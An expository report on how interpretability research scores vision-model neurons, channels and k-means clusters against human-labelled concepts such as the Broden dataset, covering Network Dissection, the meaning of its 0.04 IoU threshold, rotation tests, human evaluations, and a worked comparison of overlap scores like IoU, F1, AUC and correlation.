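# Scoring Vision-Model Neurons and Clusters Against Human-Labelled Concepts, and How Many Concepts an Explanation Needs

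## What is compared: units, clusters and labelled concepts

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image, layer by layer, into lists of numbers, until the last layer yields an answer such as "kitchen" or "dog". Engineers choose the network's shape and supply the training images, but training determines what the numbers in the middle layers stand for. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, try to work this out afterwards by comparing the numbers with labels that people have put on images. They ask whether a particular number goes up when there is a dog in the picture, whether images that produce similar numbers have something in common that a person could name, and how many names are needed when one isn't enough.

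Each comparison is between two sets of images or pixels, one defined by values the network computes and the other by a human label. A score measures how closely the two sets match.

### Units and clusters

When a trained network processes an image, the values at one of its middle layers, taken in a fixed order, form the image's representation vector. Each image's vector is a point in the same space, which has one dimension per value. A unit is one coordinate of the representation that a researcher can score alone. The simplest kind is a neuron, which yields one number per image. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define the term more broadly in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, as any function that takes an input and returns a single number. Here, "unit" covers neurons, convolutional channels and the latents of sparse autoencoders.

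In a convolutional network, each channel slides one small filter across the whole image and records the response at every position. These responses form a grid called the channel's activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier used in much of the early work, has 256 channels in its fifth convolutional layer, and each produces a 13-by-13 map for every image. Because the map preserves position, a researcher can enlarge it to the size of the image and lay it over an outline of an object, such as a dog. When one number per image is enough, the researcher can average the map, as Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did in *Net2Vec* to test whether channels could detect a concept anywhere in the image.

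Activations are matters of degree, while a set has members and non-members, so somebody has to draw a line. The usual way is to fix a fraction and say that the unit fires on that top share of its activations. With a fraction of 0.05, the unit fires on the 5% of inputs that excite it most. (Network Dissection, the best-known procedure for scoring units, draws the line at the top 0.5% of positions in the activation maps.)

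A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network with one wide hidden layer. Researchers train it to reproduce a model's representation vectors while keeping only a few hidden values, or latents, active for each input. They hope each latent will respond to only one thing. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives the layer's width as 2 to more than 100 times the length of the vector.

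Clusters come from whole vectors instead of single coordinates. The standard algorithm is k-means. One picks a number k, places k centres among the vectors, often at random, and assigns each image to its nearest centre. Each centre then moves to the average position of its images, and each image is reassigned to the centre that is now nearest. These two steps repeat until no image changes cluster. The process stops because no step increases the total squared distance between the images and their centres, but it can stop at a mediocre grouping, and a different start can give a different one. The result also depends on k, since with few centres, dogs and cats may share a cluster that more centres would have split. The algorithm never uses labels, so a cluster full of dogs forms because the network's vectors for dogs lie close together.

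Names for units and clusters help people predict what a model will do and notice when it relies on the wrong thing. For Oikarinen and colleagues, explaining a unit means giving people a readable approximation of how it responds to inputs, both those that activate it strongly and those that don't. A good approximation lets people predict what the unit will do on images nobody has checked. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to use descriptions of neurons to work out what to paste into an image to change the model's answer. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, found that several captioning models leaned towards male wording when a photograph contained a tie or a toaster, and towards female wording when it contained a cake or a hair dryer. They found this without looking inside the models, by hiding parts of images and watching the output,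 but describing the problem still requires words like "tie" and "toaster". People can name a unit by looking at the images that most excite it and writing down what they see, but Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that this takes too much labour to scale to ever larger networks.

### Concepts and the Broden labels

In this line of work, a concept is a human label together with the set of images or pixels it applies to, called its extension. Mu and Andreas write a concept as a function C(x) that equals 1 when x is an instance and 0 when it isn't, so C(x) for "water" is 1 on image regions that contain water. The score uses nothing else about the word. If every dog in a collection of images wore a collar, and no collar appeared without a dog, "dog" and "collar" would apply to the same images, and no score based only on which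 images they apply to could separate them.

The comparison depends on how finely people have labelled the images. An image-level label records only that there is a dog somewhere in the picture, while a pixel-level label, or mask, marks the pixels that belong to the dog. Masks make it possible to distinguish the dog from its collar, since the collar covers only a strip of the neck. However, they take far more work to draw, and they make little sense for some concepts, such as a kitchen, that fill the whole picture.

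Naming units requires a probe dataset, which is a set of labelled images used to examine the trained model, and a concept vocabulary, which is the full list of labels an explanation can use. The probe images don't have to be the ones the model was trained on. For example, Mu and Andreas probed a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, with images from ADE20K, a different collection of scenes.

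Most of this literature uses a vocabulary that goes back to Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled it from five existing collections: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. Fong and Vedaldi put its size at over 60,000 images. Its labels fall into six categories.

| Category | Classes | Source | Label applies to | Average images per class |
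|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | whole image | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | pixels | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | pixels | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | pixels | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | whole image | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | assigned automatically | pixels | 59,250 |

The class counts add up to 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues give the total as 1,197, probably because some labels are counted in more than one category. According to the documentation of Continental's *BrodenHandle*, software for reading data in Broden's format, one label can have samples in more than one category. The repeats seem to be among the objects, parts, materials and colours, because Fong and Vedaldi counted 682 concepts with pixel masks, which is exactly 1,197 minus the number of scenes and textures.

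To merge five collections into Broden, Bau and colleagues joined synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", removed 29 overly general terms (their example is "machine" for "car") and kept only labels with at least 10 images. A pixel can carry several labels. For example, if Pascal-Part labels a pixel "left front cat leg" and the fur is black, Broden labels it "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit that fires on that pixel therefore overlaps with all three concepts.

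Broden is still in use; *CE-FAM* (2025) describes it as a common choice in research on concept-based explanation. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that Broden lacks. Labels can also be wrong. Tokas and colleagues got inconsistent results with a later repackaging of Broden as cropped images. After looking at the images, they judged 27 of the 170 concepts mislabelled, including "clock", "mouth" and "faucet", and dropped all 27. It is unclear how many of the errors come from the original masks and how many from the cropping.

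### Scoring the overlap

Fong and Vedaldi suggest picturing concepts and channels as sets of images in a Venn diagram. They report that in many cases the two sets overlap but neither contains the other. Scores measure this overlap. One invented example, small enough to check by hand, will illustrate all the scores.

For example, k-means might put 100 images from a probe dataset of 10,000 images with image-level labels into one cluster. In this cluster, 60 images show a dog, 30 a cat and 5 a rabbit, and all 95 also carry the label "animal". No image in the dataset shows two of these animals together. The remaining 5 images in the cluster show a sofa and no animal. A sofa also appears in 35 of the animal images, so the cluster has 40 sofa images in total.

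Outside the cluster there are 20 more dogs, 10 more cats and 5 more rabbits. There are also 470 images of other animals, so "animal" applies to 600 images in the whole dataset. Sofas appear in 360 images outside the cluster, 10 of which also show a dog, cat or rabbit.

U is the cluster, C is a concept's extension, and |U| is the number of images in U. The overlap, U ∩ C, is the set of images in both. For "dog", it contains 60 images.

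- **Coverage** is |U ∩ C| / |U|, the share of the cluster that the concept applies to. For "dog" it is 60/100 = 0.60.
- **Specificity** is |U ∩ C| / |C|, the share of the concept's extension that lies inside the cluster. For "dog" it is 60/80 = 0.75.
- **IoU**, intersection over union, is |U ∩ C| / |U ∪ C|, the overlap divided by everything in either set. The cluster and the dog images together make 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 images, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.50.
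- **F1** is the harmonic mean of coverage and specificity, which works out as 2|U ∩ C| / (|U| + |C|). For "dog" it is 120/180, or about 0.67.

IoU and F1 carry the same information. Since |U ∪ C| equals |U| + |C| − |U ∩ C|, adding 1 to the IoU gives (|U| + |C|) / |U ∪ C|, and dividing 2·IoU by that gives F1, so F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Oikarinen and colleagues point out that F1 always rises when IoU rises, so the two rank any list of concepts in the same order. F1 is larger than IoU whenever the overlap is neither empty nor perfect.

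Here are the figures for all five concepts.

| Concept | In cluster | In dataset | Coverage | Specificity | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 60 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 30 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Rabbit | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Animal | 95 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Sofa | 40 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

"Animal" applies to 95 of the cluster's 100 images, but it also applies to 505 images elsewhere, so its IoU is only 95/605, about 0.16. "Dog" has the highest IoU but leaves out 40 of the cluster's images. Most people wouldn't be happy with either description. Someone looking through the cluster would probably say "pets", but that word isn't in this example's vocabulary. "Sofa" covers more of the cluster than "cat" does, yet its IoU is much lower because nine in ten sofa images are outside the cluster.

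The arithmetic is the same for a unit. U can be the set of 100 images that make up the 1% of these 10,000 that activate a neuron most. With an activation map and pixel masks, the same formulas apply to counts of pixels instead of images.

Coverage is recall and specificity is precision if one treats the cluster or the unit's firing as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it. Oikarinen and colleagues call this framing simulation, since it uses the label to guess what the unit does. In the other framing, which they call classification, the concept is the truth and the unit is judged as a dog detector. The 0.60 for "dog" then becomes the precision and the 0.75 becomes the recall. They regard the choice as arbitrary and note that published work has used both framings, which has led to conflicting definitions of precision. A reader who sees "precision 0.75" in a paper therefore has to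 check what the researchers treated as the truth. IoU and F1 are the same under both framings because they treat the two sets alike.

In medical statistics, "specificity" means the true-negative rate, which here would be the share of images outside the cluster to which the concept does not apply. By that measure "dog" would score 9,880/9,900, or 0.998, and "animal" would score 9,395/9,900, or 0.95. Almost any concept scores high on this measure when the cluster is 1% of the data. Specificity in the sense used here separates the two concepts sharply, with 0.75 for "dog" and 0.16 for "animal".

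## Network Dissection: scoring one unit against one concept

Bau and colleagues built Broden for Network Dissection, a procedure that scores every channel in a layer of a convolutional network against every concept in the collection. It treats each channel's activation map as a rough outline of the concept and measures how well that outline matches the one people drew. The trained network only has to process the images and needs no further training.

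### The procedure

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation map for each.
2. Pool the values from all positions in all images and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed. Each channel gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid positions with weighted averages of the neighbouring values.
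4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels are the unit's firing.
5. For each concept, compute one IoU between the firing and the concept's mask for the whole dataset, adding up the overlaps and the unions over the images before dividing.
6. Keep the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label, and call the unit a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.
7. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors.

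For the 256 channels in AlexNet's fifth layer, step 5 produces 306,432 scores (256 × 1,197). Each image has 169 positions per channel, so a cut-off of 0.5% leaves less than one firing position per image on average. But the firing is usually uneven. One threshold applies to all images, so a channel can fire over a large patch in a few of them and nowhere in the rest.

The maps are also coarse compared with the masks. If a dog takes up the area of one grid position, and the firing has the right size and shape but sits half a position too far to the left, the overlap is half the dog's area and the union is one and a half times its area, so the IoU is 0.33. For a dog six positions wide and high, the same shift gives 33/39, or 0.85. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) warns that a dataset-wide IoU penalises errors on small objects more than on large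 ones, and that it works less well when the maps have low resolution.

Step 5 leaves out many images. Bau and colleagues sum only over images with at least one label in the concept's category, because Broden's source collections didn't all label the same things, and a photograph without texture labels may still show a chequered floor. A channel that fires on chequered cloth in the texture photographs is therefore not penalized for firing on a tiled kitchen floor in a scene without texture labels. But it also isn't penalized for firing on car wheels in street scenes without those labels, so a texture score can make a channel look more selective than it is.

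Step 6 picks the highest of 1,197 scores and reports it on the same images, which tends to inflate the reported score. Fong and Vedaldi, who searched for the best channel for each concept, chose it on one part of the images and scored it on another. The inflation is probably slight for common concepts, but it could be larger for rare ones, since some Broden labels have barely more than ten images.

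Suppose the 100 images in the invented example are the ones that make a neuron fire. The neuron then counts as a dog detector, although the other four concepts also exceed the 0.04 threshold. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one unit may detect several concepts, but they keep only the top label for their analysis, so the result leaves out the neuron's 30 cat images.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

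Suppose the unit's firing and the concept each contain n pixels and share m of them. Their union then has 2n − m pixels, so their IoU is m/(2n − m). At the threshold of 0.04, m = 0.08n/1.04, or about 0.077n, so the two share only about 7.7% of each set's pixels. This is a weak match but well above chance. If a unit fired on a random 0.5% of pixels and the concept also filled 0.5%, the expected IoU would be about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the threshold.

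When the sets differ in size, the IoU has a ceiling. Let the unit fire on a fraction a of the pixels, and let the concept fill a fraction c. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller set, and the union can't be smaller than the larger set, so

IoU ≤ min(a, c) / max(a, c).

With a = 0.005 and c = 0.15, the ceiling is 0.033, so even a unit that fired only on this concept would not count as a detector. The limit is c = 0.125, where the ceiling is exactly 0.04. Walls take up about 16% of the pixels in ADE20K, so a unit that fires on 0.5% of the dataset's pixels could not count as a wall detector.

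The rule about which images count can raise the ceiling a little. If only half the images had object labels and a unit fired only in that half, it would fire on 1% of the pixels there, and the ceiling for an object filling 15% of those pixels would be 0.067.

For concepts below the limit, the same threshold can be lax or very strict. An IoU of 0.04 requires an overlap of 0.04(a + c)/1.04. Dividing this by a gives the required coverage, the share of the unit's firing that must land on the concept. The table assumes the unit fires on 0.5% of pixels.

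| Concept's share of pixels | Highest possible IoU | Coverage needed for an IoU of 0.04 | Coverage expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% | 2% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 10% |
| 15% | 0.03 | impossible | 15% |

So a unit can qualify as a detector of a small object even if it fires mostly on other things, but to qualify as a detector of a concept that fills a tenth of the pixels, it must fire on very little else.

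In the invented example, "animal" scores low mainly because it appears in many more images than the neuron fires on. The neuron fires on 100 images and 600 images show animals, so the highest possible score is 100/600, or 0.167. "Animal" scores 0.157, close to that maximum. 400 images show sofas, so "sofa" has a higher maximum of 100/400, or 0.25, but it scores only 0.087.

Colours are close to the limit in Broden. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so a colour fills about 9% of the pixels on average, which puts the ceiling at 0.055 for a unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels. If the unit fires on 4%, the ceiling rises to 0.44. This probably explains why Zhou and colleagues, who varied the firing fraction from 0.25% to 4%, found that more units received general labels such as colours and textures at looser settings. One of their units responded to paintings and another to horses, but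 at loose settings "brown" became the best label for both. At settings tighter than 0.5%, they identified fewer objects. Zhou and colleagues say they chose a tight threshold to bring out fine-grained concepts. That is a sensible aim, but the mix of objects and colours in their results partly reflects the setting.

### Checking the labels with people

To test whether the labels make sense to people, Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained to recognise places. In earlier work, people had written short phrases describing the images that activated each unit most strongly. Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked these phrases, and a unit counted as interpretable if they confirmed its phrase. Raters then looked at 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of the patches. They didn't know whether the phrase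 came from a person or from Network Dissection.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only the interpretable units, so the 71% at conv5, the last convolutional layer, is a share of 194 units, not all 256. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures match only a minority of the simple patterns found there. Even at conv5, label quality varies by category. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 75% of the object labels and 86% of the scene labels but only 39% of the texture labels, compared with 96% of the phrases people wrote for textures. Some mismatches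 occur because people and Network Dissection name different aspects of the same pattern. For one unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection gave "crosswalk".

Raters saw only the images that activate a unit most strongly, while IoU covers everything the unit fires on, so the two can give different results. Zhou and colleagues show a mixture of channels whose top images look like those of a consistent head detector, although its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than those images suggest. The raters' judgments therefore support the labels as descriptions of each unit's strongest responses, but are weaker evidence about the rest of its firing.

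### Rotating the axes

Single channels may not be special, because different axes can describe the same representation vectors. For example, a layer might have two channels, one whose value x₁ is high for dogs and one whose value x₂ is high for cars. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2. These contain the same information, since rotating back recovers x₁ and x₂, but the first is high for both dogs and cars.

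Bau and colleagues tested whether the number of concepts a layer's units match depends on the choice of axes. They applied a random rotation Q to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer and dissected the rotated channels in the same way as the originals. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the count fell further the more they turned the axes. If nameable concepts lay along most directions in the space, rotation would change which concepts the units match but not how many. Bau and colleagues had treated this as the default view because Szegedy and colleagues had earlier reported no difference in interpretability between single high-level units and random combinations of them.

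The rotation does not reduce the network's ability to classify images, since undoing it before applying the later layers gives exactly the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn from the rotated values directly. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They then repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object photographs. The number of detectors dropped in both networks.

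The best evidence that Network Dissection measures something real is that far fewer concepts matched the rotated channels than the original ones, even though the images, vocabulary and lenient threshold were the same.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of layer, however. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, link it to the activation function, a simple operation that many layers apply to each value separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If one reorders the channels or multiplies them by positive numbers before ReLU, the outcome is the same as doing so afterwards. Godfrey and colleagues prove that no other invertible linear change can be carried across ReLU in this way, which ties the function to the individual channels. (For a general rotation, no linear correction after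 the ReLU can make up for it on all inputs.)

They then repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. As they rotated the axes, the share of interpretable units fell in an ordinary ResNet-50, stayed level in a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, and rose in a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function at that point. Before rotation, the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50. In layers without that final activation, there is little reason to prefer the label of a single channel to the label of a random mixture of channels.

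Some evidence for special axes doesn't depend on human labels. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights matched each other significantly better along their own axes than after a rotation, so training seems to reproduce some of the individual channels. But an axis can be special without representing one nameable concept. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) distinguishes these properties by testing whether a unit carries more information about a target than a random direction does. A unit can pass this test while responding to several unrelated things.

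### Comparing networks and training tasks

Most of the remaining experiments by Bau and colleagues compare counts of unique detectors. In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominate the first two layers, while object and part detectors appear mainly in the fifth. Object and part detectors begin to appear after about 10,000 training steps, each using 256 images. Of the architectures that they and Zhou and colleagues tested, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on Places produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising many objects.

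Counting unique detectors favours networks with many units, as Zhou and colleagues concede. When they divided the count by the number of units in the layer, VGG ranked first. They prefer the undivided count because it measures how many different concepts a layer contains. The advantage of size has limits, though. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 channels, many more detectors appeared at nearly the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few new concepts.

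A network can also gain accuracy while losing detectors. Adding batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training, with an effect like that of their random rotation, but they didn't test this separately.

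Their results for self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels, are more dated. In 2017, these networks were trained on tasks such as putting shuffled pieces of an image back in place, adding colour to grey photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. They had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The network trained to add colour had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input images were all grey. According to the project page by Bau and colleagues, none of these tasks produced networks nearly as interpretable as those trained on ImageNet or Places labels.

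Later methods closed much of the gap. *UniMoCo* (2021) describes a method that can train on images with any share of labels, from none to all. The version trained without labels had more detectors in its last convolutional layer than a conventional classifier trained with all of them. Adding labels raised the total number of detectors further, but the number of unique detectors followed no clear trend. (It peaked when 10% of the images had labels.)

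*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses a different measure to compare two transformers, a newer type of network. It gives the AUC for each single dimension of the representation, which is the chance that a random image of a primate, for example, gets a higher value than a random image of something else. Guessing gives 0.5. In DINOv2, which learned without labels, at least one dimension exceeded 0.70 for 9 of 12 broad groups such as cats, flowers and furniture. In a transformer trained on ImageNet's class labels, at least one did for 11 of the 12. The best single dimension for primates was about equally good in both networks (0.82 and 0.81), but 107 dimensions passed 0.70 in the label-trained network and only 30 in DINOv2. For dogs, the best dimension reached 0.67 without labels and 0.76 with them. Labels made single dimensions more selective for most groups, but many were already selective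 without them. The weak object detectors of 2017 look like a limitation of the training tasks of that period.

### Are the scores too low to mean anything?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) considers Bau and colleagues' results weak support for the idea that networks store human concepts in single units. He points out that even the units they chose as showcases reach an IoU of at most 0.30, and that they give no reason for setting the threshold as low as 0.04. In ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, he finds that only a small fraction of units pass even this threshold and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while up to 37 different units count as detectors of "airplane".

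He is right about the threshold, and the arithmetic above makes his case stronger for small concepts, where more than 90% of a "detector's" firing can fall outside the concept. But two sets of equal size with an IoU of 0.30 share 46% of their members, so that score is somewhat better than the 30% match he takes it to be. And when the concept is much larger than the firing, a low score may be a poor measure of how exact the unit is.

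The usual reply is that the scores are for comparing networks. Bau and colleagues call the IoU "comparable across networks" and report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the order of the networks stable. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies the method to chest X-rays, keeps the threshold of 0.04 for the same reason. There, too, the number of detectors depends on the threshold, and the difference between models is what matters.

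This reply works for comparisons, such as whether rotation destroys detectors, because both sides have the same ceiling and the same chance of a lucky match. It doesn't support the claim that unit 13 *is* a lamp detector, because finding fewer such units in another network doesn't make a claim about one unit more accurate.

Freiesleben also objects that overlap doesn't show how a unit affects the network's answer, which one can test by removing the unit. In a related experiment in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) grouped the channels of a VGG16 layer by their Network Dissection labels to see whether the groups would separate the pieces of evidence behind a prediction. For each group, they traced which parts of the image contributed to the answer, then hid those parts step by step and recorded how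 fast the network's output fell. Lower scores mean a faster fall and better-separated evidence.

When layer-wise relevance propagation was used to trace contributions, the labelled groups scored 3.36 and random groups of directions scored 4.07, where lower is better. With a method based on Shapley values, the labelled groups did worse than the random ones, scoring 3.30 against 2.96. Groups that Chormai and colleagues had trained for the purpose did best with both methods (2.81 and 2.52). So a Network Dissection label is at best an unreliable guide to how a network divides up its evidence.

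### Neurons or learned directions

Comparing networks by scoring single neurons also assumes that single neurons capture each network's patterns equally well. One network may represent a pattern in a single neuron while another spreads it over twenty. The second network would then look less interpretable, even if its patterns were just as clear to people.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this with 481 online participants and two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They selected 80 neurons in each network and paired each one with a learned direction. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most strongly and recorded the activations of its whole layer. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each image's activations as a sum of non-negative amounts of ten recurring patterns. Each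 pattern is a weighted mixture of neurons, and together the ten form a dictionary. From each dictionary, they kept the pattern that was strongest in the most images.

Each participant worked with either neurons or learned directions. The right side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction, the left side showed nine that barely activated it, and the middle showed two new images. Participants had to pick the new image that belonged with those on the right, so guessing would be correct half the time. In a first experiment on ResNet50, they picked correctly in 78.8% of trials with neurons and 83.5% of trials with learned directions.

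Colin and colleagues noticed that people could sometimes solve the task without seeing any pattern, for example because all the images on one side showed monkeys. So they ran the task again with images of similar things on both sides, where they could find them, and added VGG16.

| | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| Learned directions | 85.1% | 81.5% |

ResNet50 scores 3.6 percentage points higher than VGG16 on learned directions, a significant difference, but the two networks do not differ significantly on neurons. In an earlier automated comparison based on neurons, Zimmermann and colleagues found VGG16 slightly ahead, at 89.3% to ResNet50's 87.4%.

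Colin and colleagues attribute the change to how widely each network spreads its patterns across neurons. On a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all neurons) to 1 (confined to one neuron), the learned directions averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. These directions were at least as important for the networks' decisions as the neurons they were paired with, so the gain in clarity didn't come from choosing patterns with little effect on those decisions.

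This fits the rotation test, which only rules out the idea that all directions are equally good. Neurons can be much easier to name than random directions and still be harder to understand than directions chosen to capture recurring patterns.

The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. It covers two networks and used a separate small dictionary for each neuron instead of one for the whole layer, and people could still solve some trials by recognising the type of object in the images. It also measured whether people could see a common pattern, without asking them to name it or comparing it with labels. It does not show that Bau and colleagues' ranking of architectures would change if they dissected learned directions. But it weakens the standard defence of low IoU scores, because a ranking based on neurons may partly reflect how each network arranges its patterns across them.

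## Specificity and coverage, and the scores that combine them

Network Dissection labels a unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. Methods that use other scores can label the same unit differently, mainly because scores differ in how they weigh coverage against specificity. Coverage is how much of the cluster or firing the label applies to, and specificity is how much of everything the label applies to lies inside the cluster or firing.

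### Why neither quantity is enough

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat, so "pet" is the correct label.

| Label | Coverage | Specificity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

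Of the four concepts, only "pet" has a perfect IoU. "Animal" also has perfect coverage, but it is too broad. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect specificity, but they are too narrow.

The same thing happens in the running example, with its cluster of 100 images. Suppose someone adds the label "pet" to the vocabulary and applies it to every dog, cat and rabbit in the dataset, which makes 130 images, 95 of them in the cluster. "Pet" then has a coverage of 0.95, the same as "animal", which applies to 600 images. Its specificity is 95/130, or 0.73, slightly below the 0.75 of "dog" and "cat". So coverage doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and specificity ranks "cat" above "pet" even though "cat" leaves out 70 of the cluster's images. The IoU of "pet" is 95/135, or 0.70, well above the 0.50 of "dog".

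Perhaps the most common way to check a label is to ask people whether it fits the images that activate a unit most. This measures only coverage. People checking the cluster this way would accept "animal" for 95 of its 100 images and never see the 505 animals outside it.

### Three meanings of "specificity"

Specificity here means precision, the fraction of a concept's images that belong to the cluster. In medical statistics it means the true-negative rate, which is misleading when the cluster is small. If a dataset has 10,000 images, a cluster contains 100 of them, and a concept applies to 1,000, including the whole cluster, then the concept excludes 9,000 of the 9,900 images outside the cluster. Its true-negative rate is 0.91, but its precision is 0.10, so anyone who used the label to find the cluster's images would be wrong nine times in ten. Adding 90,000 unrelated images to the dataset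 would raise the true-negative rate to 0.99 without changing the precision.

People also call a word specific when its meaning is narrow. "Spaniel" is narrower than "dog" regardless of how the unit responds. Narrow labels often have high precision because they apply to few images that could lie outside the cluster, but "rabbit" is narrower than "pet" and half the rabbits are still outside the cluster.

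*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses "specificity" in another sense. A neuron lacks it if it fires strongly on many prompts besides its label. In this report's terms, that label has low coverage.

### The main scores

IoU and F1 don't count images that are in neither the cluster (U) nor the concept's extension (C), so a concept doesn't score higher just because it is rare. When U is the set of images on which a unit fires, both scores require a firing threshold.

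F-beta lets the user weigh the two quantities differently:

F_β = (1 + β²)·|U ∩ C| / (β²·|U| + |C|)

With β = 1, F-beta is F1. Raising β gives more weight to coverage and less to specificity. "Animal" scores higher than "dog" only when β exceeds about 2.85. The right β depends on what the label is for, not on the cluster. F-beta also depends on which set one treats as the truth, so F2 under one choice is F0.5 under the other.

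The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) can use graded labels, such as the share of raters who saw a dog. One lowers the label cut-off step by step, computes specificity P and coverage R at each step, and sums P_i·(R_i − R_{i−1}). This version treats the unit's firing as the ground truth, so it needs a firing threshold. The "inverse" version ranks images by activation instead and doesn't need a firing threshold. For yes/no labels, AUPRC equals R·P + (1 − R)·|U|/N, where N is the number of images in the dataset. The second term is tiny for small clusters, so a rare label can score well only if R·P is high.

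AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random member of a set ranks above a random non-member, also has two versions. One takes the firing as the truth and ranks images by the label. The other takes the label as the truth and ranks images by the unit's activation, which requires no firing threshold:

AUC = (pairs with f(x) < f(y)) / (all pairs), where x lacks the concept, y has it and f is the activation.

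Pearson correlation also works on raw activations. With a_i for the activation on image i and c_i for the label,

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (N·σ_a·σ_c),

where ā and c̄ are averages and σ_a and σ_c are standard deviations. When both sets are rare and all values are 0 or 1, r is close to the square root of coverage times specificity. It therefore stays informative for rare concepts, much as F1 does.

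Mutual information measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the firing:

I = Σ p(u,c)·log₂[p(u,c) / (p(u)·p(c))],

summed over the four combinations of firing or not and label or not. In this form it needs a threshold. It also has no sign, so "pet" and "not a pet" get the same value, whereas correlation gives them opposite signs.

The table shows these scores for the running example, with the cluster treated as the images on which a unit fires and ties counted as half in the AUC.

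| Score | Needs a firing threshold | Dog | Cat | Pet | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | yes | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| F1 | yes | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| F2 | yes | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| AUPRC | yes | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| AUC, firing as truth | yes | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| AUC, label as truth | no | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Correlation | no | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
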